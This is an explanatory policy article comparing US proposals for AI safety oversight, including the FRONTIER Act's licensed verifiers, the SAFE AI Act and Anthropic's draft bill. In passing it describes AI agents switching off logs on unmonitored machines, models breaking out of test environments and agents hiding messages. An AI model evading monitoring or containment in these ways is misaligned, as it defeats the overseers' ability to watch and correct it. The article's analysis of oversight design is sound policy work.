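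A verifier would lose its licence if it misled the regulator, stopped being independent, used obsolete methods or approved models whose safeguards proved inadequate. In the last case, it could keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a reason to report problems even when they expect the developer to ignore them.

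### From an adverse finding to a penalty

Suppose a verifier examines a company whose research agents run on an unreleased model. The company does not monitor a third of the machines the agents use, and the verifier finds that agents have switched off the logs on some of the unmonitored machines. The verifier considers the danger serious but not imminent, and recommends monitoring every machine.

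The company could not keep this finding from the regulator because the verifier must send its report to both at the same time. The steps that follow have fixed deadlines.

| Deadline | What happens | What the regulator can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its report to the regulator and the company | The unredacted report and the records behind it | That the verifier looked in the right places |
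| Day 14 | The company tells the verifier how it will respond | Little, since this goes to the verifier | That the company described its plans honestly |
| Day 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate | Later, whether the opinion fits the evidence | The verifier's technical judgement |
| Day 30 | The company sends the regulator a summary with the opinion, and publishes a redacted report | Whether the summary is accurate and the redactions are justified | That the company has made the repairs it describes |
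| Any time | The regulator orders another assessment | Whether the repairs exist and work | The work of whoever carries out the assessment |

Suppose the company tells the regulator on day 30 that it now monitors every machine, and the verifier discovers on day 70 that it does not. The verifier has seven days to report this. The company has made a material misrepresentation, which carries a fine of up to $1 million a day. If a court accepted that the violation had continued for all 40 days, the maximum fine would be $40 million. The Under Secretary could not impose it alone, because the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to bring the case.

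If the company had instead admitted on day 30 that it would leave the machines unmonitored, it would have faced none of the penalties listed in the July bill. The bill penalizes a company for failing to hire a verifier, refusing the verifier access, missing a deadline or lying, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found the same weakness in the draft that preceded the bill. The July text directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must take corrective action, so those rules might fix this. Bullock would prefer the law itself to grant this power clearly, because courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague wording. A public report that a company had left its agents unmonitored would put some pressure on it, although the company could redact details of its safeguards.

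The bill's rules for an imminent danger are much tougher. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

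Even then, the government might depend heavily on the verifier's evidence. The bill gives officials access to the verifier's records but no express right to run the model themselves. A second assessment could expose careless work, but a regulator with nobody who could interpret the logs would have to trust the second verifier as much as the first.

### From the June draft to Trahan's revision

The bill began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered subjects such as schools and jobs. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the parts on AI safety, and the July bill changed most of them.

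| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Regulator | CAISI, the government's existing testing centre | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 | No annual budget |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
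| Government power to suspend a model | Not in the summary | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks |
| State laws | Overrides laws specifically on AI development, for three years | Overrides only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but with no end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law | No such section |

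The dispute over state laws shaped the bill more than the details of auditing did. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Bullock considered it reasonable to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones, and the July bill comes close to doing this. According to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill after the change.

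The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack and hoped the committee would take up the bill that month.

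Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, which answers the main objection to the June draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the June draft, has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Government evaluators or a licence for each model

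The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

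The sponsors published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

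The draft would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure that growth. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the choice of analysis, so a company accused of exceeding a limit could probably find a credible analysis under which it had complied.

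Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators. But developers release new models every few months, so several generations could appear before the rules applied.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on IVOs for the testing. Prior approval would let a regulator with doubts wait for better evidence, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires a finding that disaster is near. But the regulator would still rely on private verifiers to tell it which models to doubt. Because the requirement would apply only to releases, it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

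Many campaigners want standards that the government sets and enforces. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act requires audits, but the SAFE AI Act comes closer to their request on standards.

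### California's bill and the companies' proposals

California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a shield against claims for damages if an audit found that they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Such a shield makes a lenient verifier even more attractive, because the developer gains legal protection as well as a good report, and people harmed by the model lose a way to challenge the verifier's judgement.

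Connecticut has passed a milder version, according to LawAI, a law and AI research institute. The state's pilot lets it approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The pilot should eventually provide some evidence on how licensed verifiers behave, though a state program may not attract the companies that train frontier models.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states. It would also strengthen CAISI. Illinois already requires outside audits, so a federal law that faithfully adopted the states' main requirements would include those too. OpenAI's request to Congress in September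 went further by also including tests before deployment.

Anthropic's proposal became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and examine companies periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had supported openly since June.

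Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The second criticism also applies to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which uses nearly the same thresholds of harm and would make its emergency orders the only legal way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law, the administration could not have used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 on those grounds.

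Such a limit has a benefit, because the Secretary would have to give written reasons that a company could challenge in court. But it would be a serious weakness if a danger was growing and officials could not yet show that it was imminent. The July bill does cover more dangers than Anthropic's draft, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and it requires verifiers to be licensed rather than only registered.

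| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a broad goal, and developers and IVOs work out the details | Licensed IVOs | Developers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency under the July text | July bill last recorded in committee; Trahan has proposed a revision |
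| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | Probably taxpayers | The Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Department of Commerce | IVOs | Probably developers | The regulator, by withholding approval | New bill in the Senate |
| California's SB 813 | An accredited private organisation | The same organisation | Developers | Nobody; a developer that failed would lose only the liability shield | Failed |
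| Anthropic's draft | Mainly the developers, within limits set by law | Registered evaluators | Developers may pay | The government, for imminent and very large risks | Company proposal |

### Should developers hire their own verifiers?

The case for licensed verifiers starts from the government's lack of expertise. LawAI credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield with developing the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The nonprofit Fathom turned a related proposal by Dean Ball into model legislation and supported SB 813. In June, Trahan's office defended private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

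Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public goal without fixing a testing method in law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that proved unreliable. A verifier that discovered a new way for agents to hide messages could start testing for it the next day, without the long delays in updating a fixed test like China's.

Competition is also the proposal's weak point, because the verifiers would compete for the developers' business. LawAI objects that a verifier has a financial reason to be lenient with the company that selects and pays it. Suppose two licensed verifiers both produce thorough reports, but one usually demands repairs costing $200 million and the other only $20 million. A developer that wants to spend less will choose the second, and the first may have to relax its standards to stay in business.

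The threat of losing a licence answers LawAI's objection only if the regulator can discover that a verifier is lenient. Suppose lax checks raise the chance of a catastrophe at one company from 0.1% to 1% a year. The company would still have about a 95% chance of going five years without one. The regulator therefore could not rely on catastrophes to identify lenient verifiers and would have to repeat some of their work, as the bill allows.

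Bullock replies more convincingly that a federal agency could write detailed rules on funding, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment. Illinois also lets developers pay their auditors, and Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom there because the state lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing programme. Bullock acknowledges that the federal approach depends on the Department of Commerce doing the job well, and notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

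LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a company's safety. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model would risk only its licence and its reputation. Insurers would have more to lose, though only up to the policy's limit.

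A simpler change would keep the licensed verifiers but have the Under Secretary assign one to each company and set the fee. The researchers in Gujarat did this with good results. Verifiers would still compete over methods, as Fathom wants, because one that did better work could win more assignments.

### Too few qualified people

All these proposals would draw on the few hundred people who work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. OpenAI's pilot gives a rough idea of the demand. Apollo Research's assignment there took six people four months and covered one type of risk, which amounts to 24 person-months. A full assessment of four types of risk at that depth would take 96 person-months, so repeating it every six months would occupy 16 people continuously. Doing this for six very large developers would take 96 people.

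The field could just about supply that many, but they would be a large share of everyone qualified, and companies and governments want to hire the same people. Most of the assessments would also start at around the same time, because under the July bill a one-year deadline begins for every very large developer once the first licensed IVO has room for a client. If that IVO could serve only one of them, the others would depend on more verifiers obtaining licences within the year.

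The bill addresses the shortage in two ways. It would let an IVO hire specialists as subcontractors, so an accounting firm could run an assessment and pay a biosecurity laboratory to do part of it. The IVO would remain responsible, and the subcontractor would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. These reports would help Congress notice a shortage but would not train more people to do the work.

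Government evaluators would not remove the shortage, since the SAFE AI Act would need people with the same skills, probably on lower pay. A legal requirement could ease the shortage in the longer run by assuring new evaluation organisations of some work. It would be sensible to begin with the largest companies, as the July bill does, and extend the requirement as the evaluation field grows.

The White House may test the supply of auditors before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, the task force President Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If every developer has to find an auditor in the same month, some will probably settle for whoever is available.

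### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has long used delegated checks in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

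Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation experts concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but it did not understand the software well enough to know that it should.

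An IVO would be safer than Boeing's arrangement in one respect, because its staff would not work for the company they were checking. The regulator could still end up in the FAA's position if it received long reports on AI systems that none of its staff understood. In the hypothetical case of the unmonitored machines, someone at the Department of Commerce would have to recognise from the records that the verifier had missed a group of agents, or that the proposed repair would not work. The June draft would have helped CAISI hire such people by giving it $100 million a year and letting it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill gives the regulator more to judge but includes neither the money nor the higher pay.
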